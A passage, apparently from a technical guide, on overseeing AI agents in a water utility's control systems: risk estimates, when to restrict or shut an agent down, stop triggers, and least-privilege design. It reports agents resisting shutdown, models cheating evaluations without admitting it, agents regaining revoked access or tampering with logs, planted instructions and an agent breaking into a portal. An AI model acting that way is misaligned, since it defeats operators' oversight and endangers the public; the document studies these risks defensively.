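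Using a second AI to check the first may add little. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns of "correlation failure" among agents that run on the same model. How much a checker helps depends on how far its mistakes differ from those of the person or system it checks. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). But if the AI misses everything that the person misses, together they miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

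Even AI checks that are unrelated to each other would be modest safeguards by industrial standards. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, gives the safety layers of an example caregiving robot illustrative success rates of 0.90 to 0.95. Each layer would fail between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 20, no better than the weak end of SIL 1. CISA and its partners go further, saying that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

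### The water company's case

This example assumes that the agent issues one dangerous dosing command a year that could cause an overdose at plant B, which has no independent chlorine cut-off. The local controller refuses any chlorine target above 2 milligrams per litre, and this limit fails 1 time in 100. ("Limiting what the system can command" covers how to design such a limit.) A separate chlorine meter has its own alarm, and the operators' response to it fails 1 time in 10. The expected frequency of harm is therefore 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year.

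| What the agent can affect | Dangerous commands a year | Limit fails | Operators fail | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chlorine target only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Also the operators' display | 1 | 0.01 | No credit (1) | 0.01 |
| Also the controller limit | 1 | No credit (1) | No credit (1) | 1 |

A frequency of 0.001 per year means once in 1,000 years on average, or a chance of about 2% over 20 years. The event could happen in any year, including the first.

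Now suppose the company replaces the separate meter and alarm with a dashboard that the agent fills in. If the agent misreads the chlorine level as too low, it raises the dose and shows the operators the same false reading, so they have no reason to act. The operators no longer count as a safeguard, and the frequency rises to 0.01 per year, or a chance of about 18% over 20 years, even though their skill and the agent's permission to dose haven't changed.

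If the controller accepts new limits from the level 3 server, the agent can use its leftover administrator rights to raise the limit too. No safeguard is then certain to remain, so the company should expect harm about once a year. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since the agent would not raise the limit every time. Bridges and colleagues say that when layers depend on one another, analysts must replace LOPA with a fault tree or event tree, which follows each combination of failures separately. If the agent raised the limit on one occasion in five (an assumed share), harm would occur 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.21, times a year, which is still about 20 times as often as with a limit the agent cannot change.

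Analysts compare the result with a target the company set in advance. If the target is 0.0001 a year for an event that could make thousands of people ill, even the best version of plant B needs a further tenfold reduction. The version with the agent-filled dashboard needs a hundredfold reduction, the most that a SIL 1 function can provide. If the agent can change the limit, the plant needs a 10,000-fold reduction, the most that SIL 3 allows. Removing the agent's access to the limit would be much cheaper than buying a SIL 3 system.

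If Plant A has an independent cut-off that the agent cannot reach, and the cut-off fails 1 time in 100 (again an assumed figure), harm from an overdose falls from once a year to once every 100 years on average, even when the agent controls both the display and the limit.

These figures cover only one initiating event. An operator might also type a wrong target, or the controller might fail. The company needs to calculate the risk from each cause separately and add the results. The calculation for a controller fault cannot count the limit inside that controller as protection.

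### The weakest number

The estimate of one dangerous command a year is the least reliable figure in the calculation. Engineers have decades of records on valves and pressure sensors, and the SIL formulas deal with random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. An AI model's wrong commands are not random in this sense. If an unusual combination of weather and demand leads the agent to order too large a dose, it may do so every time that combination returns, and never otherwise. The rate of dangerous commands then depends on how often those conditions occur, or on what an intruder does if the cause is planted false instructions.

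Chambers ranks evidence by how closely it matches the case, from records of the same process at the same site down to unsupported published figures. A company with a new agent has almost no evidence of the highest-ranked kind, and even a record without dangerous commands would prove little at first. If the agent issued an average of three dangerous commands a year, occurring independently, it would still have a 5% chance of issuing none in a year (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a year, the company would need three years without a dangerous command, and to show that it is below 0.1 a year, it would need 30.

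The model would have to stay the same throughout, but a supplier may replace it several times in three years, and the old record may not apply to the new version. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber challenge, Mythos 5 overstepped roughly seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues more generally that rapid advances may make past failures a poor guide to future ones. Reid and colleagues add that researchers often disagree about how to measure agents' failure rates.

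Simulation can supply evidence faster. The agent makes about 315,000 decisions in three years, so simulating that many without a dangerous command would provide as much evidence as three years of operation without one. This works only if the simulation includes the conditions that cause trouble. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that the most serious infrastructure crises involve surprises and cascading failures outside what AI designers have modelled, and a simulation would probably leave these out too.

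Companies also undercount initiating events. Bridges and colleagues find that plant staff may leave out faults that somebody corrected before they caused a problem. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but industry reports about two. If an operator spots a dangerous target and corrects it in time, the initiating event has still happened, and the company should count it.

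### Ranges and false precision

Because the agent's rate is so uncertain, the company should use a range. Chambers reports that, under the standards, a company may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system, or about one in 11 years. An agent that sets dosing targets is part of the control system, so 0.1 a year is a reasonable lower end. The upper end is a judgement, and ten a year would mean about one dangerous decision in 10,500.

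| What the agent can affect | Harm per year at 0.1 commands | At 1 command | At 10 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chlorine target only | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Also the operators' display | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Also the controller limit | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

(At ten commands a year the simple multiplication tends to overstate the harm in the upper two rows, because the first dangerous command would reveal a faulty safeguard and the company could repair it.)

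If the agent can change the limit, the estimated risk exceeds the company's target of 0.0001 by a factor of at least 1,000 across the whole range, so the company does not need a better estimate to know that this access is unacceptable. If the agent can affect only the chlorine target, the estimated risk meets the company's target at the lower end of the range and exceeds it by a factor of 100 at the upper end. In this case, better evidence or another safeguard could change the decision. The section "Deciding whether to shut the system down" covers whether to restrict the agent or stop it in the meantime.

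A fair criticism of such calculations is that they present guesses as measurements. Bridges and colleagues, who helped to invent LOPA, have seen analysts "cook" the numbers by adding favourable factors until the result meets the target. They expected companies to use LOPA for perhaps 1 to 5% of scenarios and complain that many now use it for all of them, even though an experienced team's judgement is often as good. Chambers warns that engineers who concentrate on estimating human error can overlook the barriers that would limit its effects.

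For conventional equipment, this objection is not very serious, because the method is only meant to find the right order of magnitude. In an example from the 61508 Association, a pressure protection system at first appears to reduce risk by a factor of 777. Allowing for more shared causes of failure lowers the factor to 717, and allowing for imperfect tests as well lowers it to 295. The exact figure is unreliable, but all three results fall within SIL 2.

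The objection is much stronger for an AI agent, because even the order of magnitude of the first number is in doubt. A company that reports "0.001 harmful events a year" to its regulator without a range is claiming knowledge it does not have. But whether the agent in plant B errs once a decade or once a month, giving it control of the display makes harm ten times more likely, and letting it change the limit as well makes harm another hundred times more likely. These ratios depend on the safeguards, which engineers can inspect and test. A useful assessment therefore records the range, the assumptions behind each safeguard and the model version, and the company repeats it whenever one of these changes.

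## Deciding whether to shut the system down

An operator needs more than an estimate of risk to decide what to do when something looks wrong. Suppose the water company's night shift finds that the agent's account has changed an alarm limit at plant B. The agent may be faulty, an intruder may be using its account, or a technician may have borrowed the account and forgotten to say so. Finding the cause will take days, but the company has to decide now what to let the agent do until then.

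People disagree about when to shut down an AI system that has access to critical systems. Some think the access alone is reason enough. Others think the operator should remove the access and keep the AI system. Still others think the AI system may operate as long as people can stop it safely.

### Is access alone a reason for shutdown?

The argument for shutting down every AI system with access to critical infrastructure has two premises, that the worst case is a catastrophe and that nobody can verify it will not happen. The second premise has real support. Perez reviews mathematical work on whether designers can build an agent that reliably lets people switch it off, including Elliott Thornley's proof that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to stop people from pressing their shutdown button, or in some cases try to get it pressed, even when they lose something by doing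 so. The patience and discernment that make an agent useful can strengthen this tendency. Testing does not settle the matter either. Perez notes that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it.

An operator does not have to shut down an agent it cannot verify if it can verify the equipment around it. Perez draws this conclusion from the same mathematics. Because nobody can guarantee that a stop mechanism inside the agent will work, he wants permissions and barriers outside it that work regardless of what the agent does. At plant B, for example, the dosing pump cannot raise chlorine above 20 milligrams per litre, whatever command the agent sends. A policy based on access alone would treat Diablo Canyon's document tool the same as an agent with administrator rights over a power grid.

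In the worst case, shutting a system down could also let an electrical failure cascade, because people are too slow to stop some of these failures. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis, when a fallback to manual control would most depend on it. They see the problem as how to limit and supervise AI in infrastructure, not whether to use it. This objection to shutdown is much weaker where conventional automation can do the same job, as it did at the water company before the agent was introduced.

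The case for immediate shutdown is strong for some connections and weak for others. It is strongest where the possible harm is very large, nothing outside the agent limits that harm, and a good fallback is ready.

### Removing access but keeping the system

Isolating a dangerous AI system, rather than shutting down the data centre that runs it, can spare people who have nothing to do with the problem. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article from the financial technology trade publisher A-Team Insight, discusses a British proposal for emergency powers to shut down data centres. The same data centre may also run trading and settlement systems for other firms, and a shutdown would interrupt them all. The article recommends narrower measures, such as revoking the AI system's credentials, blocking its tools and freezing its queued tasks.

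These measures work only if the operator knows every path the system can use. A-Team Insight acknowledges that a targeted stop is harder to carry out than a blunt one. Queued tasks may still run, and a backup copy may start in another region. At the water company, staff might remove the agent's permission to write to the plant controllers but overlook its administrator rights on the level 3 server, which the agent could use to restore that permission. A faulty agent can also still mislead operators who keep reading its advice.

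Isolation may also prevent less disruption than it seems to. Once the water company isolates its agent, the fallback has to run the pumps and set the chlorine dose, as it would after a shutdown. The company keeps the agent's forecasts and its working memory for investigators, which is a good reason to isolate first and shut down later. But isolation disrupts the plants about as much as a shutdown does, so the company can treat the two as one option when it compares disruption.

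### Operating only while a safe stop is possible

Sharma and Pursiainen defend the third position. Drawing on recent international standards work, they accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and they reserve high-consequence decisions for people. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* takes a stricter view, arguing that organisations should give agents no access until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. It proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and ceased all activity. It says the drill must include teams of agents, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

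Many present systems might fail this condition. Perez found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm he analysed. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element for physical harms and for agents was mostly the technical means. (Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact share deserves some caution.)

A more serious objection is that a working stop mechanism prevents harm only if somebody uses it in time. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Those riders could see the danger and needed no expertise to press the button, whereas operators at a waterworks may have to infer the danger from a few numbers on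 a screen. At plant B, overdosed water reaches the outlet valve in 90 minutes.

Critics also worry that stopping mechanisms will themselves cause damage. The most extreme version of this worry is the headline of a Washington Examiner opinion piece against a bill in the US Congress, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Perez gives more ordinary examples. An abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and halting one train affects others across the railway network. These examples are reasons to avoid a crude stop, but they are not objections to requiring a safe one.

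The third position is the best of the three as a condition for running an AI system at all, but it is incomplete. It requires the water company to have a tested way to stop the agent before connecting it, but does not cover whether the night shift should use it.

### Comparing the cost of each option

The night shift's choice depends on how likely it is that the agent is compromised, meaning that an intruder controls it or that it is acting against the company's intentions for some other reason. Call this probability *p*. It refers to this agent tonight, given the warning signs, and so differs from the yearly rate of dangerous commands in the previous section. For each option, the company calculates:

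expected cost = cost of the option itself + *p* × harm the option would still allow if the agent is compromised

The company picks the option with the lowest expected loss. This includes losses from the option itself, such as any harm from stopping the system, and the harm a compromised agent could do before the investigation ends. The company leaves out later harm because it will choose again then, with better information.

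Suppose the investigation takes three days, and a compromised agent with its present access would cause $50 million of harm in that time. The company could restrict the agent to a narrow range of chlorine doses, enforced by controls the agent cannot change. This would cost $20,000 and reduce the harm to $5 million, which remains because the agent would still run the pumps. A full shutdown would cost $220,000 and prevent all of the harm from a compromised agent. Of that sum, $120,000 would pay for extra staff and less efficient pumping. The other $100,000 is the expected cost of the fallback failing, which has a 1% chance of happening and would interrupt the supply at a cost of $10 million.

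| Option | Cost of the option itself | Harm left if the agent is compromised | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | $50 million | $50 million × *p* |
| Restrict | $20,000 | $5 million | $20,000 + $5 million × *p* |
| Shut down | $220,000 | $0 | $220,000 |

Restriction costs $20,000 more than continuing but prevents $45 million of harm if the agent is compromised, so it is better than continuing when *p*, the probability of compromise, exceeds 20,000 ÷ 45,000,000, or about 0.044%. Shutdown costs $200,000 more than restriction and prevents the remaining $5 million of harm, so it is better than restriction when *p* exceeds 200,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 4%.

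At a probability of 1%, for example, the expected cost is $500,000 for continuing, $70,000 for restriction and $220,000 for shutdown. At 10%, the costs are $5 million, $520,000 and $220,000, respectively.

The thresholds also determine how many false alarms the company should tolerate. A probability of 4% is one in 25, so the company should be willing to shut down a sound agent up to 24 times for every time it catches a compromised one. The threshold for restriction is about one in 2,250. If managers judge the night shift by how often its alarms turn out to be real, the staff will probably learn to act too late.

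Without the restriction option, the company would have to choose between continuing and shutting down, and shutting down would be the better choice for any suspicion above 0.44% (220,000 ÷ 50,000,000). A cheap restriction therefore lets the company act on weak suspicions and makes a full shutdown unnecessary for suspicions between 0.44% and 4%.

Staff will rarely know *p* precisely. If they can only place it between 1% and 10%, with every value equally likely, they can use the average, 5.5%, because each expected cost changes in proportion to *p*. At 5.5%, the company should shut the agent down. If they place *p* between 0.1% and 3%, restriction is best throughout that range, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure.

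The company must also count harm to everyone. If it expected to pay for only a fifth of the damage and ignored the rest, it would estimate the harm that restriction would not prevent at $1 million instead of $5 million. It would then wait to shut the system down until *p* passed 20%, while its customers bore most of the risk. This is one reason not to let the operator set the thresholds alone.

### What moves the thresholds

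The figures above count sickness and damage as a $50 million cost, but some harm cannot be repaired at any price. The table shows how irreparable harm and other changes to the original example affect the decision. Each row makes one change.

| Assumption | Restrict above | Shut down above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.044% | 4% |
| Irreversible harm, counted at five times its cost | 0.009% | 0.8% |
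| Ten possible deaths, restriction prevents nine | 0.015% | 1.3% |
| Ten possible deaths, restriction prevents none | 0.044% | 0.19% |
| Fallback fails 1 time in 10 | 0.044% | 22% |
| Fallback fails 1 time in 2 | 0.044% | Never |

Irreversible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence because the company loses the chance to learn and correct its mistake. It can usually restart an agent it stopped needlessly, but it cannot recall unsafe water after people have drunk it. Giving such harm five times the weight divides both thresholds by five. The multiplier is a value judgement, and the company should agree on it with its regulator before an emergency. The same multiplier should apply to irreversible harm caused by stopping the agent.

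The rows on deaths add an assumed $10 million for each of ten deaths. With deaths included, the choice depends heavily on which harms a restriction would fail to prevent. If the narrow dosing range prevents nine of the ten deaths, the company can still respond to most suspicions below 1.3% by restricting the agent. But if the deaths would come from a loss of water pressure at a hospital, a limit on chlorine would not prevent them, and shutdown becomes the better choice at a probability of about 0.2%.

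Many people object to putting a price on a death. The company can instead set a ceiling on the chance that somebody dies during the investigation, such as one in 10,000. If a compromised agent would have a one in two chance of killing someone under its present access, the company may keep that access in place only while *p*, the probability that the agent is compromised, is below 0.02%. If restricting the agent reduces that chance to one in 20, the limit on *p* rises to 0.2%, above which the company must shut the agent down. The ceiling must also cover the fallback, or the company could meet it by shifting the danger to the operators' manual work.

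A weak fallback weakens the case for shutdown. If manual control fails one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred, the expected harm from the stop rises from $100,000 to $1 million, and shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability that the agent is compromised is above 22%. If manual control fails half the time, restriction leads to less expected harm even when the company is certain that the agent is compromised. That result is correct, but it reveals a serious fault in the company's preparations, because the company can no longer safely switch off a system it knows to be dangerous. Under Sharma and Pursiainen's condition, the company would never have run the agent.

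The same formula can be used to test the argument that access alone justifies a shutdown because even a tiny probability is enough if the worst case is bad enough. If the suspicion is one in a million and a shutdown costs $200,000 more than restriction, the harm left after restriction would have to exceed $200 billion to justify the shutdown. A company that supplies 400,000 people and has pumps of limited size is unlikely to cause that much damage. The figure is less implausible for a national power grid, but shutting down the wrong system there would also cost far more than $220,000.

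### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline faced a similar decision in May 2021, though no AI was involved. The company operates the largest US pipeline for refined fuel, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. It came from the criminal group DarkSide, which had encrypted files.

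Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the company's response to the attack to Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, and staff began the shutdown at about 5:55. By 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were closed. They did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and they wanted to keep the malicious software out of the OT that runs the pipeline, if it was not already there.

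The lines did not start returning to service until the evening of 12 May. The next day, about 70% of petrol stations in North Carolina had no fuel, as did about half of those in Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia, according to BOE Report (2021), an energy news site. Panic buying made the shortage worse, and at the peak more than 15,000 stations were empty. Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High on Slow Recovery* (2021) reports that 11,667 still had no fuel on 17 May, although the pipeline was fully operational again.

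The Colonial Pipeline shutdown raised petrol prices less than people thought at the time. Average prices reached their highest level in seven years, but the economy was also recovering from the pandemic. The economists Tsvetanov and Slaria used daily city-level prices to separate the two causes. They attribute an increase of only 4 cents a gallon in the affected areas to the shutdown, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). Prices do not measure all the harm, however, such as a day's work missed by a driver who finds every pump empty.

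Blount told Congress that the shutdown was "absolutely the right decision" and that the response had stopped the malicious software from spreading. He was defending his own company, and his testimony does not show that the software would have reached the OT if the pipeline had kept running. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Senator Rob Portman called disconnecting the operational system an appropriate response but pointed out that it had made the pipelines unusable.

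The decision to shut down looks reasonable given what staff knew at 5 a.m., though the outcome can't show whether it was right, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. An attacker in control of a fuel pipeline could do great harm, and the company had no quick way to rule this out. KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack* reports that even with its data backups, the company would have needed days to find the extent of the damage. Colonial's lack of options is harder to defend. It had no dedicated plan for ransomware, and it might have kept much of the fuel moving if it could have cut off the office network and quickly shown that the OT was clean.

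Unlike Colonial, which had to stop its service, the water company can stop its agent and keep the water flowing if the fallback works. Halting all four plants would be closer to what Colonial did, and the tanks would supply water for only twelve hours.

The case also shows that the length of a stop matters more than the speed of the shutdown. Colonial needed fifteen minutes to close the pipeline and more than five days to begin reopening it. Tsvetanov found almost no effect on prices until the end of that period, so a stop of a day or two might have cost drivers little. For the water company, if costs grow in proportion to time, an investigation that takes thirty days instead of three would raise the cost of shutdown to about $2.2 million and of restriction to about $200,000. The threshold above which shutdown is better than restriction would then rise from 4% to 40%, assuming a compromised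 agent would do its damage in the first few days. If the harm also grows tenfold, the threshold stays at 4%.

### Triggers for stopping and for restricting

Colonial's supervisor could act within the hour because every employee had authority to stop work if they believed safety was at risk. An operator with that authority still needs to know which signs should lead to a stop. If people haven't agreed on those signs in advance, they argue about the evidence after the shutdown. Perez recounts that after the US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company objected that nobody had shown any harm.

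The strength of a sign of compromise depends on how much more often it appears when an agent is compromised than when it is sound. Suppose the water company normally puts the probability of compromise at 0.1%. A sign that is ten times as common with a compromised agent raises that probability to about 1%, which calls for restricting the agent. A sign that is a hundred times as common raises it to about 9%, which calls for stopping the agent. Two independent weaker signs have the same effect as one stronger sign, but if one broken sensor produced both, they count as a single weaker sign.

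Neither Perez nor Sharma and Pursiainen give a list of triggers for a waterworks, but the thresholds suggest one. The company should isolate the agent at once and change to the fallback if:

- the agent, or somebody using its account, changes its permissions, an alarm limit, a safety function or a log without authorisation
- the agent keeps acting after an order to stop, or regains access that staff removed
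- an outsider has obtained its credentials, or it has carried out instructions that an outsider planted
- an independent instrument contradicts what the agent reports about something that could injure people
- an independent safeguard blocks a dangerous command, and staff cannot explain why the agent issued it
- staff can no longer see what the agent is doing while it still has write access.

Tampering with logs or alarms is grounds for shutting the system down at once, even when it has done no physical harm, because it weakens the safeguards and destroys evidence the company would need for later decisions. Operators should still use the quickest safe shutdown sequence. If stopping a pump abruptly could burst a water main, for example, they should slow it down first.

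Other signs are too weak for a stop, or point to a problem that a narrower range of action can contain. The company should restrict the agent if:

- its doses begin to differ from what laboratory samples would justify but remain within safe limits
- weather, demand or water quality moves outside the conditions in which the company tested it
- the supplier replaces the model, or another operator reports that the same model has exceeded its instructions
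- staff discover access that nobody intended the agent to have, and reliable logs show that it has not used it
- an independent safeguard is out of service
- the fallback is unavailable, or too few people are on shift to run it.

The last of these is difficult because a missing fallback makes it more dangerous both to keep the agent running and to stop it. Restricting the agent gives the company time to repair the fallback or call in staff. If a sign from the first list appears before this is done, the company has to compare the two dangers and may have to keep a suspect agent running within tight limits for a few hours.

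The changed alarm limit at plant B is on the first list. The night shift should isolate the agent from all four plants, since it uses the same account everywhere, and start the fallback. Someone should then check the chlorine target and the alarm limits by hand, in case the agent has already changed them. If it turns out that a technician borrowed the account and changed the limit, the company should not count the decision as a mistake, even though it will have spent about $120,000 on extra staff and less efficient pumping.

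## Limiting what the system can reach

The night shift had to isolate the agent because its account could change an alarm limit, a permission nobody had meant to give it. Without that permission, neither a faulty agent nor an intruder with its password could have changed the limit. The company had broken a rule that security engineers call least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires.

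Five sets of official advice are relevant to applying this rule. Two were mentioned earlier, the joint OT guidance of December 2025 and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber centre, wrote with its partners. The third, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), covers industrial systems with or without AI. Zero trust means checking each request for access, even from inside the network, because an intruder may already be there. The other two come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* covers network connections to industrial systems, and the interim advice of August 2026 covers AI agents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

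### Does the job need AI?

CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology already does the job, since AI adds hardware and software to maintain and defend. In their example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. ASD's ACSC suggests first asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

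For chlorine dosing, the water company's alternative to the AI agent is a printed table that gives a higher target for warmer water. Suppose a trial finds that the table works as well as the agent at plant D, where the borehole water varies little, but less well at the other three plants, which draw from rivers. The company can then stop using AI for chlorine dosing at plant D without losing anything, but doing the same at the other plants would mean giving up the savings the agent brings.

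This check often fails because the people doing it have already chosen the product, and they compare it with doing nothing instead of with a cheaper rule. Having to write down the case for a connection makes this mistake harder to make. Under the NCSC principles, a company should do so before adding any new OT connection, stating its purpose, the risk the company will accept, what will come to depend on it and which senior person owns the risk. That person can later be asked why the connection is still open.

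### Sending data out of the control network

CISA and its partners prefer to keep an AI system outside the control network and have equipment inside push data out, so that the AI works on a copy. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no standing route into the plant. Installing the AI inside the network, as the water company did, is the easiest way to give it plant data but lacks this protection. The NCSC principles apply the same outbound approach to every link. The OT side should open all connections, so that the firewall never has to accept one from outside. When an outsider must reach a device, the connection should pass through an intermediary in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network segment between the plant and everything else.

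An outbound connection can still bring commands in. If a plant server requests a file from an outside computer, the reply could contain a new chlorine target. A company can prevent this by installing a data diode, hardware that physically passes data in only one direction, so that a mistaken firewall setting cannot reverse the flow. The NCSC principles recommend copying the plant's historian one way into a second historian in the DMZ, which office systems can query.

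The DMZ copy can also serve as the audited staging area that CISA and its partners recommend, where software checks data and records what passes through. For example, it might accept a chlorine reading only if it is a number between 0 and 20 with a valid time. Format checks alone can miss something hidden in an encoded field, so the software should also decode the field and check its contents.

Sending plant data through a diode to outside copies delays its arrival at the AI. A diode also returns no confirmation, so lost readings may go unnoticed unless the sender numbers them. The copies outside the plant give thieves another target. The biggest drawback is that an AI system behind a diode can only advise, which tempts companies to build a second path for its commands. The NCSC principles warn that an inward diode followed by software that cleans the incoming data is not a full safeguard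 for two-way traffic. A flaw in that software could let an attack through, so the principles call for hardware to check the structure of the data first.

Separation also weakens over time. CISA's zero trust guide lists the usual ways this happens: someone connects an isolated network to another, misconfigures a virtual network, or writes an access rule that is too permissive. A forgotten radio link inside a plant may not appear on the network diagram. Data diodes also don't correct false readings, so a faulty sensor will still mislead the AI.

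### Blocking everything else

For the connections that remain, the firewall should block all traffic that is not on an allowlist. Turner describes a four-level scale in the NCSC's August advice, from unrestricted network access to no external access, where the model runs on the company's own computers. A company that cannot list every destination in advance can use a proxy, an intermediary that identifies the type of each request and sends anything outside agreed limits to a person for approval.

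In a plant, the list can be very fine. The CISA guide describes read and write permissions for single data points inside a controller. The agent could have permission to start pump 2 and to read the chlorine alarm limit, but not to change that limit. (The next section covers which values it may write.)

An allowlist blocks routes that nobody thought of, but it cannot make a permitted destination safe. OpenAI's agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal while looking for data, and an allowlist of Australian statistics sites might well have included that portal. Allowlists also need upkeep, because each new pump or supplier address needs an entry. A missing entry can halt a useful function, and an old one leaves access open after it is no longer needed.

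Agents may also find weaknesses in the barrier itself, so the NCSC wants several layers of isolation and regular checks of each. Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that a company can mistakenly believe its barrier is closed.

### Identity and credentials

At plant B, the night shift could not tell whether the agent, an intruder or a technician had changed the alarm limit, because all three could have used the same account. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, based on a cryptographic key that no person or other program uses. The company keeps a register of approved agents, rejects any key not listed there and regularly checks the register against the agents that are running.

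A separate identity shows which account acted, but not who was directing it. In a hypothetical case from the same guidance, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action. Engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

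Short-lived credentials reduce what such an attacker gains. The ASD's ACSC advises that a credential should cover one task and expire when the task ends, and that the system should check permission at each request instead of once at start-up. Suppose the water company replaces the agent's permanent password with tokens that last five minutes and work for one plant. Someone who steals a token can misuse it only at that plant and for at most five minutes, whereas a stolen password would have worked at every plant until someone changed it.

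The drawback is that the company must keep a new service running. Three plants that each need a new token every five minutes use 864 tokens a day. If the service fails once in 10,000 requests (an assumed rate), the agent misses a turn about every 12 days. A missed turn does no harm if the local controllers keep their last settings, but a long outage would force the company to switch to its fallback.

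Short-lived tokens also do little against an intruder who stays on the agent's server and keeps requesting new ones. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests a proxy that adds the credential to each request after it leaves the agent. The agent never holds the credential and so cannot leak it, though whoever controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy.

### Separating the model from the software that acts

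An LLM agent has a model service, which only exchanges text, and execution software, which turns that text into actions. The two can run on different computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises keeping them separate from each other and from supporting systems where possible.

With this separation, a break-in at the model's supplier does not by itself expose the plant's credentials, because the model service never has them. The company also gains a second place to cut the connection. But it now depends on a link to the supplier, often over the internet. Running the model locally removes that dependence but requires suitable computers and staff to maintain them.

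The separation does not restrict the model if the execution software will run any script the model writes, since the model can then use every permission that software has. ASD's ACSC proposes dividing the work further, so that one agent reads, another acts and a third coordinates them. The agent that reads technicians' notes would then have no write access to the pump or chlorine controls. A planted instruction could still get through if the reading agent repeats it as advice and the acting agent follows it, so the company should limit what the reading agent can pass to the acting agent.

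### AI inside purchased equipment

A vendor can add AI to a controller or pump drive that an operator has used for years. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask for the contractual right to disable such features, an inventory of the product's software, the location of any AI model it uses, and a version that works without a constant internet connection. The vendor should warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice.

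These terms help prevent a vendor from opening a route into the plant that the operator never assessed. However, a small utility may have little bargaining power, and it may pay more or lose functions it wanted. The right to switch the AI feature off can also fail in practice, because the switch may remove the AI's advice from the screen while the device keeps sending data to the vendor, or a later update may turn the feature back on. The operator can detect both problems by switching the feature off, watching the network traffic, and repeating the test after each update.

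### Where the agencies' advice differs

Several agencies signed more than one of these documents, so the differences mostly reflect the intended readers. ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote mainly about agents in office IT, while the zero trust guide is for people who run plants.

The guidance differs most on which tasks an agent may do. The ASD's ACSC guidance restricts agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, rules out chlorine dosing. The joint OT guidance is less strict and advises operators to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop. The NCSC's August advice lets companies choose how much autonomy to allow and calls for stronger controls as autonomy grows. For an LLM agent whose mistakes could make people ill, the ACSC's stricter rule is the better starting point. A company that departs from it should be able to identify a barrier outside the agent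 that would contain such mistakes.

Offices and plants also weigh security against availability differently. An office can usually lock an account and sort out the problem in the morning. CISA calls emergency access in a plant "non-negotiable" and warns that slow approvals drive staff to unofficial workarounds. A plant can have both security and emergency access if its emergency accounts belong to people, are short-lived and closely audited, and can never be used by an agent.

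The hardest conflict is over where to check permissions. ASD's ACSC wants a central service to approve each request and every call to carry cryptographic proof of identity. But CISA wants OT identity systems to be separate from office ones, and each part of the plant network to be able to run without outside help. It also says that most OT networks have no authentication or encryption. If the water company put the central service at head office, a broken cable could stop its plants from getting requests approved. It should put the service inside the control network and check the agent's identity at a gateway in front of the old controllers, though the connection between the gateway and the controllers would remain unprotected.

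### The water company, before and after

The redesign needs a few more assumptions. Plants A, B and C each have 200 settings, including controller limits, that the level 3 server can write, for a total of 600. Each plant has four pumps. The agent calls a supplier's model over the internet, and the server's firewall allows connections to any address.

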